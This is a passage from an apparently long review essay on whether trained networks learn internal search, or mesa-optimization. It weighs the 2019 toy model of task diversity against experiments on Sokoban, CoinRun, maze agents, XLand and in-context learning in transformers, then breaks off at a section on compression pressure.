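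A fixed start-up requirement has a similar effect. Suppose that any search requires a fixed 2,500 in addition to $x^2$. The gain from search is then $N/4 - 2{,}500/N$, which is negative below $N = 100$ and positive above it, so the best $x$ jumps from 0 to 50 at $N = 100$. Whether learned search should appear gradually or suddenly therefore depends on the shape of $f$, which nobody has measured.

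### Levels that share structure

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model and list several of its weaknesses. The most important for experiments is the assumption that every instance needs a completely different policy, which is false for the levels of a video game. In every Sokoban level, a box pushed into a corner that isn't a target is stuck there. A network that learns this on one level can use it on all the others. The route that a particular box takes around particular walls is much less useful on other levels.

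The formula can be changed to allow for shared structure. Suppose that a share $s$ of the tuning helps on every instance and the rest helps on only one. Each instance then gets $(P - f(x))\left(s + \frac{1-s}{N}\right)$, and the condition for the best $x$ becomes

$$f'(x^*) = \frac{1}{s + (1-s)/N}.$$

The right-hand side replaces $N$ as the effective number of instances. If a tenth of the tuning carries over, 100 levels count as about 9, and no number of levels counts as more than 10. With the quadratic cost, $x^*$ then never exceeds 5, whereas in the original model it is 100 from 200 levels onward, so even a little shared structure can remove most of the incentive to learn search.

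The number of game levels is therefore not $N$. Hubinger and colleagues admit that $N$ is vague, because one can divide an environment into instances at different levels of detail. One environment might always have the same broad features but random details. Another might have two very different kinds of instance, with little variation within each kind. It is unclear which has the larger $N$. They suggest considering what happens when diversity changes at one level of detail and stays constant at all the others.

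They also assume that $f$ does not depend on $N$, because a search algorithm looks the same in any environment, though they concede that this can't be completely true. Search requires predicting what each action will do. If every level had its own rules, the network would need a separate way to predict consequences in each, and $f$ would grow with $N$. For the argument to work well, the instances need to have the same rules but different solutions, as in Sokoban, chess and Go. They call such environments "diverse, branching". Branching matters too, because a game can have endless levels and still offer few choices worth thinking about.

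### Training sets of different sizes in Sokoban

Guez and colleagues had varied the number of training levels before the formula appeared. They trained networks on 1,000, 10,000 or 900,000 of the easy Sokoban levels, and networks with few levels practiced on the same ones many times. For each number of levels, they compared the generalization gaps of DRC(3,3) and the one-layer DRC(1,1). The gap is the share of training levels solved minus the share of unseen levels solved.

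With 10,000 levels, the generalization gap was 6.5% for DRC(3,3) and 33.5% for DRC(1,1). The larger network, DRC(3,3), also generalized better with 1,000 and 900,000 levels. Guez and colleagues found a similar pattern with about 800, 5,000 and 22,000 levels of Boxworld, a game in which the agent has to collect colored keys and open boxes in the right order.

Networks trained on 1,000 levels also solved a smaller share of their own training levels. In ordinary supervised learning, a small training set is easier to fit because the network can memorize it. Guez and colleagues attribute the difference to exploration. A reinforcement learner must solve a level at least once before it can memorize the solution, and a large collection includes easy levels that teach skills for harder ones. The toy model leaves out this effect because it treats $P$ as a fixed budget that goes further when there are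 fewer instances. Here, the variety of levels changed how much the agent learned from each training step.

The larger network's better generalization is what one would expect if it had learned a planning procedure that works on any board. But DRC(3,3) has only 17% more parameters than DRC(1,1), about 2.04 million compared with about 1.75 million, while it needs about three times as much computation and runs nine layers in sequence per move instead of one. The experiment therefore shows more about the effect of time to compute than about the effect of capacity.

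Two comparisons could help separate these factors. In the first, Guez and colleagues trained both networks to imitate an expert player, which removes the need for exploration. The networks had similar training errors on small datasets, but DRC(3,3) still did better on new levels, so exploration alone does not explain its advantage. The second would use DRC(1,9), which has the same number of parameters as DRC(1,1). Guez and colleagues trained it for their architecture comparison but left it out of the experiment on the number of levels.

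This experiment did not examine the networks' internals, and the later studies that did so for DRC networks did not vary the number of training levels. Taufeeque and colleagues found that even a DRC(1,1) can form a plan, so the 33.5% gap could come from a network that plans weakly or from one that memorized its levels and does not plan at all. Testing the prediction about diversity requires distinguishing these cases. Probing DRC(3,3) networks trained on 1,000, 10,000 and 900,000 levels would do this, as long as the researchers controlled for skill.

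### CoinRun, mazes and Procgen

OpenAI ran the largest experiments on the number of training levels, using games it built for them. In a procedurally generated game, a program creates each level from a random number, so researchers can set how many levels the agent sees and test it on others. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, in which a character must get from the left end of a level to a coin at the right end without touching any obstacle.

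Agents trained on between 100 and 16,000 levels, or on an unlimited supply from which each agent saw about two million. Every agent trained for 256 million steps, whatever the number of levels. The experiment was repeated five times with two networks, one with three convolutional layers and a deeper one. In a second game, RandomMazes, the agent had to find a goal while seeing only the nine-by-nine patch around it, and it used the deeper network with an added LSTM memory. The table gives the percentage of unseen levels that the agents completed.

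| Training levels | CoinRun, small network | CoinRun, deeper network | RandomMazes, deeper network with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 72.5 | 84.8 | 68.1 |
| 4,000 | 78.4 | 95.9 | 77.8 |
| 16,000 | 87.6 | 97.8 | 87.5 |
| Unlimited | 90.0 | 98.3 | 99.4 |

Test performance rose with the number of training levels in every column. The deeper network completed 96% of new CoinRun levels after training on 4,000. In RandomMazes, the agent needed 64,000 levels to reach a similar score, so the same number of levels does not provide the same diversity in every game. The deeper network's advantage also depended on the number of levels, since both networks completed about 67% of new CoinRun levels after training on 100. An even larger network, with more layers and twice as many channels, did better, but Cobbe and colleagues saw diminishing returns beyond that.

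The effect that Guez and colleagues found in Sokoban also appeared in a third game, CoinRun-Platforms, where the agent had to collect several coins scattered over a larger level. Its average score on its own training levels fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 16.0 with unlimited levels. Cobbe and colleagues also thought that a varied set of levels works as a curriculum.

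*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to Procgen, a set of 16 games. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the generalization gap. In many of the games, performance on the training levels improved as the training set grew past a certain size. Networks with two and four times as many channels, and so about four and sixteen times as many parameters, learned faster and generalized better. A small three-layer network almost completely failed to train.

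Another experiment reduced the diversity by having the agents always play the same levels in the same order, moving on only when they had completed the current one. The agents became competent at the first several levels of most games but rarely got past the twentieth. When Cobbe and colleagues tested them on a randomly chosen sequence of levels, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

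These results show that diversity discourages memorization, but they probably don't support the prediction about search. Hubinger and colleagues said that search is good at generalizing, but heuristics also generalize. A rule such as "jump when a saw is just ahead" works on every CoinRun level, including the ones the agent has never seen, and a network that follows it compares no alternatives. Cobbe and colleagues deliberately designed the Procgen games so that success depends mainly on recognizing important objects and making the right immediate movements, with minimal need for memory. A rising test score in these games probably marks a change from memorized sequences to general rules, while the toy model concerns a change from general rules to search.

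The same caution applies to network size. A network with sixteen times the parameters could generalize better because it has room for a search procedure, or because it recognizes objects better. The mazes are a more promising place to look for search than CoinRun, because an agent has to choose between corridors whose ends it can't see, but a simple wall-following rule can also solve many mazes. Researchers need to look inside the agents to tell which explanation is right.

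### What CoinRun agents represent

Jacob Hilton and colleagues did this for CoinRun in *Understanding RL Vision* (2020). They trained a convolutional network for about two billion steps to choose each action from a single small image, without memory. The trained network failed about one level in 200. It also outputs a value, which estimates the probability that it will finish the level. They traced this value back to the activations of the third of five convolutional layers and found features that respond to coins, saws, enemies and the edges of platforms.

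They confirmed that the agent uses these features by editing its weights. When they blinded it to saws, it failed on 12.76% of levels because of a saw, up from 0.37%, and other kinds of failure hardly changed. Blinding it to enemies moving left raised the failure rate due to those enemies from 0.16% to 4.69%. The agent blinded to saws still did better than an agent playing with invisible saws, so the network evidently had other ways of detecting them.

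The unedited agent's failures are consistent with a player that only reacts to what it currently sees. In one case, a moving enemy briefly hid a saw while the agent was in the air, and by the time the saw reappeared it was too late to avoid it. An agent with memory might have remembered the saw. Hilton and colleagues did not test for plans, so their work doesn't rule out that the network looks ahead a few steps, but everything they describe is object recognition followed by an estimate of success and a choice of action. The value output is not an objective in the 2019 sense unless the network uses it to rank possible actions, and they report no sign of that.

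With only 100 training levels, this structure disappeared. The value rose smoothly as the agent moved through a level, which suggests that the network had memorized how many steps remained. Its features also responded to irrelevant background objects. Hilton and colleagues then trained two networks at each of seven training-set sizes. Two researchers scored the features by how consistently they picked out the same objects and whether their effect on the value made sense. The table gives the averages of their published figures.

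| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features scored as interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

All the networks completed more than 99% of their training levels, so the difference between them does not come from some failing to learn. The comparison is designed almost as a clean test of the 2019 predictions would be, but it measured whether people could make sense of the networks' features, not whether the networks searched.

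Hilton and colleagues' diversity hypothesis is that interpretable features tend to appear at a given level of abstraction if and only if the training data is diverse enough at that level. CoinRun randomizes the arrangement of objects, and the interpretable features are about objects. The game has only a few visual patterns, and the earliest layers seem to contain memorized combinations of colors. The rules of play are also few and simple, and the later layers contain mixtures of features that are hard to decipher. Hilton and colleagues regard the hypothesis as "highly unproven". The scoring was subjective, the two researchers could sometimes guess how many levels a network had been trained on, and they stopped scoring once the trend seemed clear.

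If the hypothesis is right, it makes the toy model's vague $N$ somewhat more concrete, because diversity would affect a network only at the level where it occurs. Randomizing the arrangement of saws and platforms leads to general detectors for saws and platforms. Getting a general procedure for comparing plans would presumably require randomizing which plans work. Sokoban levels do this, since a small change in the walls can mean that the obvious first push makes the level unsolvable, but CoinRun levels mostly don't, because the coin is always to the right.

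### Inside a maze-solving network

Mazes are a better test because the correct route differs from level to level. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a convolutional network with 3.5 million parameters that another team had trained on 100,000 generated mazes from the Procgen set. The agent is rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always in the five-by-five area at the top right of the maze during training. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes still goes to the top right. This shows what the network learned to pursue, but not whether it searches for a route.

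Mini and colleagues found 11 channels, out of 128 in a layer about halfway through the network, that track the position of the cheese. When they replaced these channels' activations with those from a maze where the cheese was in a different place, the agent's most likely action at the point where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner changed in 40% of cases. It changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. They then set just one of the layer's 32,768 activations, at a position they chose, to a high value. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese, though this did not work for all positions. Moving the cheese itself redirected the agent more reliably, which suggests that the network has other circuits for finding it.

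This result is better evidence of flexible computation than any test score from CoinRun. The network cannot have memorized a direction for each maze, because it takes different routes through the same maze when the researchers change one number. Somewhere after this layer, it must combine the target's position with the arrangement of the walls. But a representation of the target is weaker evidence of search than a representation of a plan would be, and Mini and colleagues did not trace how the network turns the target's position into a route.

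The network might find the route by spreading a signal outward from the target through the open corridors until it reaches the agent, much as the routes grow in the DRC. It might also fill in dead ends until one corridor remains, or prefer corridors that lead roughly toward the target, which may be right often enough. These mazes have no loops, so only one direct route connects any two squares. Researchers therefore can't use this game to repeat the experiment in which the Sokoban network compared two routes to one target.

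The agent has to choose between two destinations, the cheese and the corner, and Mini and colleagues studied how it does so in about 5,000 mazes. They predicted the choice with 82.4% accuracy from three distances involving the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that the agent reaches the cheese. The straight-line distance from the decision point to the cheese predicted the choice even after they accounted for the number of steps along the path. An agent that compared the lengths of both routes would have no reason to use the straight-line distance. The choice looks more like a heuristic, in which cheese that appears close attracts the agent. The network could still use something like search to compute the route to its chosen destination.

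A later study, *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, extended this work to mazes with several targets. Its main finding is that the network selects targets by "spatial gating". Regions with strongly negative activations mark places of interest, and they become much more positive as the agent collects the objects there. This explains how a network can work through a list of targets without a separate channel for each. A network could use this mechanism to choose its next target without comparing plans.

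### Restricting the task

If diverse tasks favor learned search, narrow tasks should discourage it, and Hubinger and colleagues suggested training on narrow tasks as a possible safety measure. A developer could replace one general system with many AI services, each trained on a restricted task, that together offer the same abilities.

Sokoban is a very restricted task, with one kind of board, one goal and little to do except move and push boxes. Yet the DRC learned an internal plan that guides its moves, and it sometimes walks in circles, which makes sense only as preparation. *Pacing Outside the Box* (2024) reports that 82.39% of these walks disappeared when researchers made the network compute without moving for as many steps as the walk would have taken.

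Chess is equally narrow in subject matter. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the policy network of the chess program Leela, which proposes moves in a single forward pass. Before the study, one of them was already convinced that a network this good at chess puzzles had to be doing something like search. They found that the network looks ahead in some positions.

The safety proposal does not distinguish between a task with a narrow subject and a task with few possible situations. Sokoban has a narrow subject but an enormous number of situations. There are 635,376 ways to place four boxes on an empty eight-by-eight area, before counting the possible positions of the walls, the targets and the player. The argument for search depends on variety of situations, not of subject. By that standard Sokoban and chess are diverse, and they confirm the diversity prediction more than they contradict it.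 They do undermine the idea that a developer could avoid learned search by training each system in only one domain.

To get the intended effect, the developer would also have to restrict the situations the system faces. The Procgen agents that always played the same levels in the same order became competent at those levels but did far worse on level sequences chosen at random. Most useful services, such as planning delivery routes or writing code, need to deal with new situations every day, so few customers would accept this limitation. Specialization might still limit what a learned planner plans about, since a network that has only ever seen Sokoban can only plan the movement of boxes, but it does not change the probability that a planner appears.

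Even training on a single situation may not keep a network from learning to search. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a network that trains on one long and complicated maze and has to output the whole path. Listing every turn would take many bits, while a general procedure for solving mazes would take fairly few. If the training process favored short descriptions strongly enough, it might find the general procedure, and the network could then solve any maze after seeing only one.

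## Task diversity and learning algorithms inside sequence models

Every Sokoban level has the same rules, so gradient descent can build them into the weights, and the network only has to deal with the layout at run time. If the rules or the goal also change from task to task, the network has to learn the current task from what it has just seen. Hubinger and colleagues thought research on such networks came closer to producing mesa-optimizers than any other work of the time. They named two papers, *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* by Wang and colleagues and *RL²* by Duan and colleagues.

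### Learning inside the activations

Both papers concern meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent trains on many tasks so that it becomes good at learning new ones. One example is a game with two levers. In each round, one lever, chosen at random, pays out 90% of the time and the other pays out 10% of the time. The agent gets 100 pulls per round. The network's memory lasts for the round and then resets, and its input at each pull includes the agent's previous choice and the result.

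Gradient descent changes the weights over many thousands of rounds. The better lever changes between rounds, so the weights cannot store which one it is, but the way to find it stays the same: try a lever, remember the result and prefer the lever that has paid out more. Training therefore favors weights that carry out this procedure, while the results of the pulls go into the memory. If the researchers then freeze the weights, the agent still improves within every new round, and this learning happens entirely in its activations.

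Wang and colleagues argued that a network which solves very different environments without retraining must be running its own learning procedure. That seems right, but the procedure need not be an optimizer. In the lever game, one agent might estimate each lever's payout rate and pull the lever with the higher estimate, so it compares options by an explicit standard. Another might keep pulling a lever until it fails and then switch. This second agent ends up on the better lever about 90% of the time, although it remembers only its last pull and never compares the levers.

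The lever game also has only two versions, so an agent can succeed by recognizing which one it is in. With thousands of versions, recognition requires storing a long list of tasks, and a general way of learning becomes more advantageous. Several experiments have varied the number of training tasks to find out when networks switch from recognizing stored tasks to using a general learning method.

### Thresholds in the number of tasks

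Most of these experiments use transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. In a transformer, an operation called attention lets each position in a sequence gather information from earlier positions. If the sequence contains examples of a task, the network can use them to handle the next case without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, chose a problem for which they could calculate the best possible predictions. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, $w$. The network sees up to 16 examples, each consisting of an input $x$ and a noisy output $y = w \cdot x + \varepsilon$, and must predict the output for the next input. They drew $M$ such tasks at random, trained the network only on these, and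 tested it on new ones.

Two methods of estimating $w$ serve as reference points. The memorizing method keeps a list of all $M$ training tasks and averages them, giving task $w^{(i)}$ a weight

$$p_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \left(y_j - w^{(i)} \cdot x_j\right)^2\right),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. Tasks that fit the examples well get large weights. No method has a lower average error on the training tasks. The general method is ridge regression, which calculates

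$$\hat{w} = \left(X^\top X + \sigma^2 I\right)^{-1} X^\top y$$

from the examples alone, with the inputs in the matrix $X$ and the outputs in $y$. It works best if any $w$ can occur.

With up to about 64 training tasks, an eight-layer transformer predicted almost exactly as the memorizing method does, performing very well on the training tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, its predictions moved closer to those of ridge regression. With $2^{15}$ (32,768) tasks, it matched ridge regression even on tasks halfway between two training tasks.

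Raventós and colleagues then gave the network more data without adding tasks. Below a threshold between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks, the extra data made the network's predictions more like those of the memorizing method. Above it, the predictions became more like those of ridge regression, even though memorizing would have given a lower training loss. The threshold rose roughly in proportion to the length of $w$, reaching about $2^{15}$ for 16 numbers and $2^{16}$ for 32. The space of possible tasks grows exponentially with that length, so the network cannot be succeeding by memorizing enough tasks to cover the space.

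Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, had found a similar change in image classification. They made tasks from a set of handwritten digits by multiplying the pixel values by a random matrix and shuffling the ten labels, so the network could not know which label went with each digit until it saw examples. With few training tasks, the network classified images from those tasks correctly from the start and didn't improve as it saw more examples. With more tasks, it improved over the sequence, but only on the training tasks, so it was using the examples to recognize the task. It learned new tasks only after training on at least 8,192 tasks.

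By then the procedure was fairly general. A transformer trained only on scrambled digits classified pictures of clothing with 62% accuracy after 99 examples. A network updated by ordinary gradient descent after each example reached 51%, and an LSTM trained the same way as the transformer reached 28%. On CIFAR10, a harder set of color photographs, the transformer reached only 19%, compared with 10% for guessing.

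Model size has opposite effects in the two studies. Kirsch and colleagues found that the general procedure appeared only in large enough transformers. Raventós and colleagues found that a four-layer transformer switched to a general procedure at between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks, far fewer than an eight-layer one needed. These results are consistent if a network needs some minimum size to represent a general procedure and extra capacity lets it memorize more tasks. Kirsch and colleagues also compared architectures and found that performance depended more on how much information a network can carry along the sequence than on its number of parameters. The predictions about memory and capacity are hard to separate here, as they were in Sokoban.

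Training on more tasks did not always help. Kirsch and colleagues saw the loss stay almost flat for long periods, about 35,000 steps in one run, before it dropped sharply. This plateau lengthened as the number of tasks grew, so some networks trained on very many tasks were still on it when training stopped at 50,000 steps. Larger batches shortened the plateau.

### Later revisions

The threshold may not be permanent. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), using regression, classification and a game of guessing the contents of an urn from a series of draws. The networks again changed from memorizing to general predictions as the number of tasks increased. But in the urn game, the predictions drifted slowly back toward memorizing as training continued, even with many tasks. This contradicts Raventós and colleagues'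 claim that extra training above the threshold only brings the network closer to the general method.

The time before a network returned to memorizing grew superlinearly with the number of tasks. With enough tasks, the network may never return to memorizing, or may do so only after more training than anyone runs. The next section covers a proposed explanation based on a tradeoff between how well each strategy fits the data and how complex it is.

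In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on ten-state Markov chains, processes that jump between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. With fewer than about 94 training chains, a transformer learned to recognize them. With between 94 and about 7,000, it first learned a general method and later switched to recognizing the training chains. With more than 7,000, it should keep the general method indefinitely, though the researchers extrapolated the 7,000 figure from how long the switch took with fewer chains.

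| Task | Network | Number of training tasks at which behavior changes |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambled image classification | Transformer | At least 8,192 to learn new tasks |
| Regression with eight numbers | Eight-layer transformer | 16,384 to 32,768 |
| Regression with eight numbers | Four-layer transformer | 2,048 to 4,096 |
| Markov chains with ten states | Two-layer transformer | About 94 for a general method, about 7,000 to keep it |

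The lower threshold of 94 depends on the training process as well as the data. At that number, some of 64 random starting points led to the general method early in training, while others had not done so after 50,000 steps. When Gibson and colleagues slowed only the learning of the general method, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorization by telling the network which chain it was seeing, the threshold rose tenfold. They conclude that the two methods compete during training and that whichever becomes useful first suppresses the other. The toy model in the previous section leaves out this competition because it assumes that training selects the best use of a fixed budget.

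Two studies reproduce the basic effect in models simple enough for mathematical analysis. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the error on new tasks grew during training with 10 tasks and fell steadily with 100. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) kept the training data at 1.2 million prompts and raised the number of tasks from 24 to 192, with fewer prompts per task, and the gap between performance on training tasks and on new tasks shrank. This comparison separates the effect of task diversity from the effect of more data better than most.

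The number of tasks is only one kind of diversity. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) separately varied the number of regression tasks and the range of directions that the hidden numbers $w$ could point in. Networks trained on many tasks from a narrow range solved new tasks within that range but not outside it. Networks could solve tasks outside their training range once its angle reached about 120 degrees, regardless of the number of layers. Hubinger and colleagues suspected that diversity at different levels of detail might matter in different ways, and this experiment is a concrete example.

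### Adaptive agents in XLand

These tasks are small, and none requires action. DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team asked similar questions about reinforcement learning on a far larger scale in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). Their agent, AdA, plays in XLand, a simulated 3D world that DeepMind introduced in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021). Each task combines a landscape, a game with a goal, and possibly other players. The 2023 version adds rules about objects, such as one that replaces a yellow sphere and a black cube with new objects when they come close together. The agent often cannot see these rules and has to discover them. The space contains more than $10^{40}$ possible tasks.

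AdA gets between one and six attempts at each training task. Its memory persists between attempts and resets when the task changes, as in the lever game. With its weights frozen, the agent improved with more attempts on over 80% of 1,000 test tasks. On 30 hand-designed tasks, its median score rose about as quickly as human players' did. In one task, where some combinations of objects lead to a dead end, it tried different pairs on its first attempts, found one that worked, and then repeated the solution more efficiently.

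The team compared training on a pool of 200 million tasks with training on a pool of 25 billion. The larger pool improved scores on new tasks, most clearly on those where the agent did worst, and the larger of two networks benefited more. The researchers suggest that large networks are especially prone to overfitting a small pool. More task diversity therefore improved adaptation even beyond 200 million tasks, but the experiment showed no sign of a threshold like those in regression.

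The size of the pool also does not determine how varied an agent's training is. AdA did much worse when it trained on tasks drawn uniformly from the pool than when a program selected tasks at the edge of its ability. When a plain recurrent network replaced AdA's transformer, the agent failed to adapt, but adding attention to the network recovered most of the transformer's performance. Longer memories also gave better results, particularly when the agent had many attempts.

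AdA's experiments with objects look like search, but the agent tries the options in the simulated world, and the 2019 definition requires search inside the network. A network could store "this pair failed" and follow a learned rule to try another pair next, without predicting either outcome. Training also teaches part of the agent to predict rewards and actions four steps ahead, so any representation of the future found inside AdA would be partly due to that training. The team reports only behavior, which leaves open what kind of algorithm AdA uses.

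### Attention as gradient descent

In *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), von Oswald and colleagues argued that a transformer can fit a small model to the examples in its input by using its attention layers to take steps of gradient descent.

The simplest case is a regression task without noise. The input contains $n$ examples, and the squared error of a candidate $w$ is

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(w \cdot x_i - y_i\right)^2.$$

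One gradient step of size $\eta$ starting from $w = 0$ gives $w_1 = \eta \sum_i y_i x_i$. The prediction for a new input $x_q$ is therefore

$$w_1 \cdot x_q = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\eta y_i)\,(x_i \cdot x_q).$$

In an attention layer, each position produces three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the query of one position with the keys of the others and adds up their values, weighted by how well the keys match. Without the softmax, which normally turns the matches into percentages, the output is $\sum_i v_i\,(k_i \cdot q)$. If the key is $x_i$, the query is $x_q$ and the value is $\eta y_i$, this output equals the prediction after one gradient step.

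Suppose the examples are $x = 1$, $y = 2$ and $x = 2$, $y = 4$, so the correct rule is to double the input, and let $\eta$ be 0.1. The gradient step gives $w_1 = 0.1 \times (2 \times 1 + 4 \times 2) = 1$. For a new input of 3, where the correct answer is 6, this weight gives a prediction of 3, and attention computes the same value, $0.2 \times 3 + 0.4 \times 6 = 3$.

Another layer can take another step if the first layer also updates the examples. Each example's position uses attention to calculate its own prediction, $w_1 \cdot x_i$, and subtracts it from $y_i$, leaving an error of 1 for the first example and 2 for the second. A second layer with the same keys and queries turns these errors into a correction of 1.5, which raises the prediction to 4.5. Each further layer halves the remaining distance to 6. A network with eight such layers can take eight steps in one forward pass.

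The equations show that a transformer with specific weights can run gradient descent, but training might not find those weights, as *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) points out. Von Oswald and colleagues reported strong evidence that training does find their construction when attention-only transformers learn simple regression tasks. Deeper attention-only transformers learned a faster variant of gradient descent, which von Oswald and colleagues called GD++.

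In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), von Oswald and colleagues extended the idea from regression to predicting the next element of a sequence, and they took the term "mesa-optimization" from the 2019 paper. They hypothesized that the network builds a temporary model of the particular sequence, with parameters $\Phi$, and improves it by gradient steps on an objective $L_t$ as each new element arrives. If the elements are vectors $e_1, e_2, \ldots$ and each depends linearly on the one before, a natural objective is

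$$L_t(\Phi) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{s=1}^{t-1}\left\lVert \Phi e_s - e_{s+1}\right\rVert^2.$$

If the hypothesis is true, this objective and the steps that reduce it arise as a by-product of training the network to predict, without anyone programming them.

Later theory shows that this result depends on the data, even for a transformer with a single linear attention layer. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) gives a condition on the data under which training such a network is guaranteed to produce this kind of mesa-optimizer. When the condition fails, the trained network generally does not carry out ordinary gradient descent.

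### Pretrained language models

In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Dai and colleagues extended the gradient-descent account to language models, although these learn from ordinary text rather than long series of regression problems. Shen and colleagues disputed this extension in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023). They objected that the supporting experiments trained networks directly on in-context tasks, and that the weights in the theoretical constructions do not resemble those of real language models.

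Shen and colleagues also found that in-context learning and gradient descent react differently to the order of the examples in pretrained models. In the equations above, a gradient step on all the examples adds up one term per example, so shuffling them changes nothing, whereas the answers of language models often depend on the order. They concluded that the equivalence of the two processes remains an open hypothesis.

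This objection rules out the simplest version of the account, in which the network takes one gradient step on all the examples together. It does not rule out a version with one step per example, because then the order of the examples matters. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) reports that a variant of gradient descent that follows the order in which information passes through the layers resembles in-context learning more closely than standard gradient descent does. It also reports that untrained networks, which cannot learn in context, reach similarity scores comparable to those of trained ones, so some of the earlier evidence for the equivalence was weak.

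Other papers propose variants of plain gradient descent. Some use preconditioning, which rescales the gradient differently in different directions, and *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes a variant for classification that uses kernels, which measure the similarity between inputs. These variants may be closer to what transformers do, but finding that a network runs gradient descent is less informative when the term covers more algorithms. The best support for the gradient descent account still comes from small networks and regression tasks, and the evidence that it describes language models is weak.

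### What is searched, and where the objective is

If a transformer runs gradient descent in its layers, it is arguably an optimizer in the 2019 sense, since gradient descent is one. It searches over possible values of $w$ or $\Phi$, and its objective is the error on the examples in the input.

The claim is weakest for a single layer. Starting from $w = 0$, the layer adds up the examples' outputs, weighted by their similarity to the new input. It never calculates an error or considers a second value of $w$, and it could equally be described as answering the way similar examples did. The claim is stronger for several layers, because each position then holds the error left after the previous step, and the next layer uses these errors to make its correction. The errors represent the objective fairly explicitly, and researchers could test this by changing them and checking whether the next correction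 changes as the equations predict. However, the activations never contain the candidate $w$ itself, only its predictions for particular inputs. And if search means evaluating several candidates and returning the best, gradient descent doesn't qualify, since it keeps adjusting one.

The ridge regression answer minimizes an error plus a penalty on large values of $w$, but the formula gives that answer directly, much as Demski's missile steers without comparing courses. Raventós and colleagues showed that their network's predictions match those of ridge regression. A network could make the same predictions by taking gradient steps toward this answer or by calculating it some other way, so the match does not settle whether the network is an optimizer.

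The formula for the memorizing method looks more like search than ridge regression does, because it scores every stored task by how well it fits the examples. It then averages the tasks, however, instead of choosing one. Gibson and colleagues found nothing like this list of scored tasks inside their memorizing networks. The networks condense the sequence into a single summary that identifies the chain, and later layers use the summary to produce the right probabilities. When the researchers replaced the summary with one from a different chain, the network predicted according to that chain.

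Their networks' general method involves no optimization either. To predict what follows state A, one attention layer marks each position with the state before it, and the next layer finds the positions that followed an A and averages the states there. This circuit, called an induction head, learns the probabilities of a chain the network has never seen. It does this by counting, without an objective or a set of candidates. As predicted in 2019, greater diversity here led the network to work out at run time what it could no longer store, but it did not learn to search.

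Even the clearest cases of gradient descent in context optimize a model's fit to data, not a plan of action. An XLand agent that fitted a model of the hidden rules this way would still need a way to choose actions, and a heuristic could provide it. The training in these experiments also directly rewards learning from examples, since nothing else works on a new task. Hubinger and colleagues were mainly concerned with optimization that appears because it helps with some other task, rather than training in which optimization is itself the task. In-context regression is close to the second case, so it shows that gradient descent can find such algorithms when the tasks call for them, but gives much less evidence about how often they appear when the tasks do not.

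## Compression pressure: regularization, limited capacity and simple solutions

Hubinger and colleagues saw a reason to expect search even in tasks that, unlike those in the previous section, do not directly reward learning from examples. Training tends toward simple solutions, and a search procedure can be a very short way to specify a complicated policy.

### Search as a short description

The description length of an algorithm is the number of bits needed to specify it. A table with the right move for every chess position would be impossibly long, but a program that looks ahead can choose a move in any position using only the rules, a way of judging positions and a loop. Hubinger and colleagues therefore regard a mesa-optimizer as a highly compressed version of the policy it carries out. They expect search to provide the most compression where details vary but high-level structure stays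 the same, as in chess. Search would probably not shorten a classifier trained on random noise, because noise has no structure to exploit.

Their example of a single long maze, where a strong enough pressure toward short descriptions favors a general solver over a list of turns, can be put into numbers. Suppose the path passes 10,000 junctions with two exits each, and a general maze solver takes 2,000 bits (both figures are invented for illustration). The minimum description length principle, which DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, use to connect compression with generalization, prefers the model $M$ of some data $D$ that minimizes

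$$H(D \mid M) + C(M).$$

$C(M)$ is the number of bits in the model $M$, and $H(D \mid M)$ is the number of additional bits needed to specify the data $D$ given the model.

| Model | Bits in the model | Bits still missing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess at every junction | About 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| List of turns | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| General maze solver | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |

The list gets every turn right, but its total is no better than guessing, so it compresses nothing. On a path with only 1,000 junctions, the list would have a better total than the solver. The argument therefore depends on the length of the answer. This differs from the toy model of diversity, where the result depends on the number of instances and there is almost no reason to search when there is only one.

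The example works only if the network receives the maze as input. Otherwise the solver would have to store the layout, which would take about as many bits as storing the path, or more.

### Where the pressure comes from

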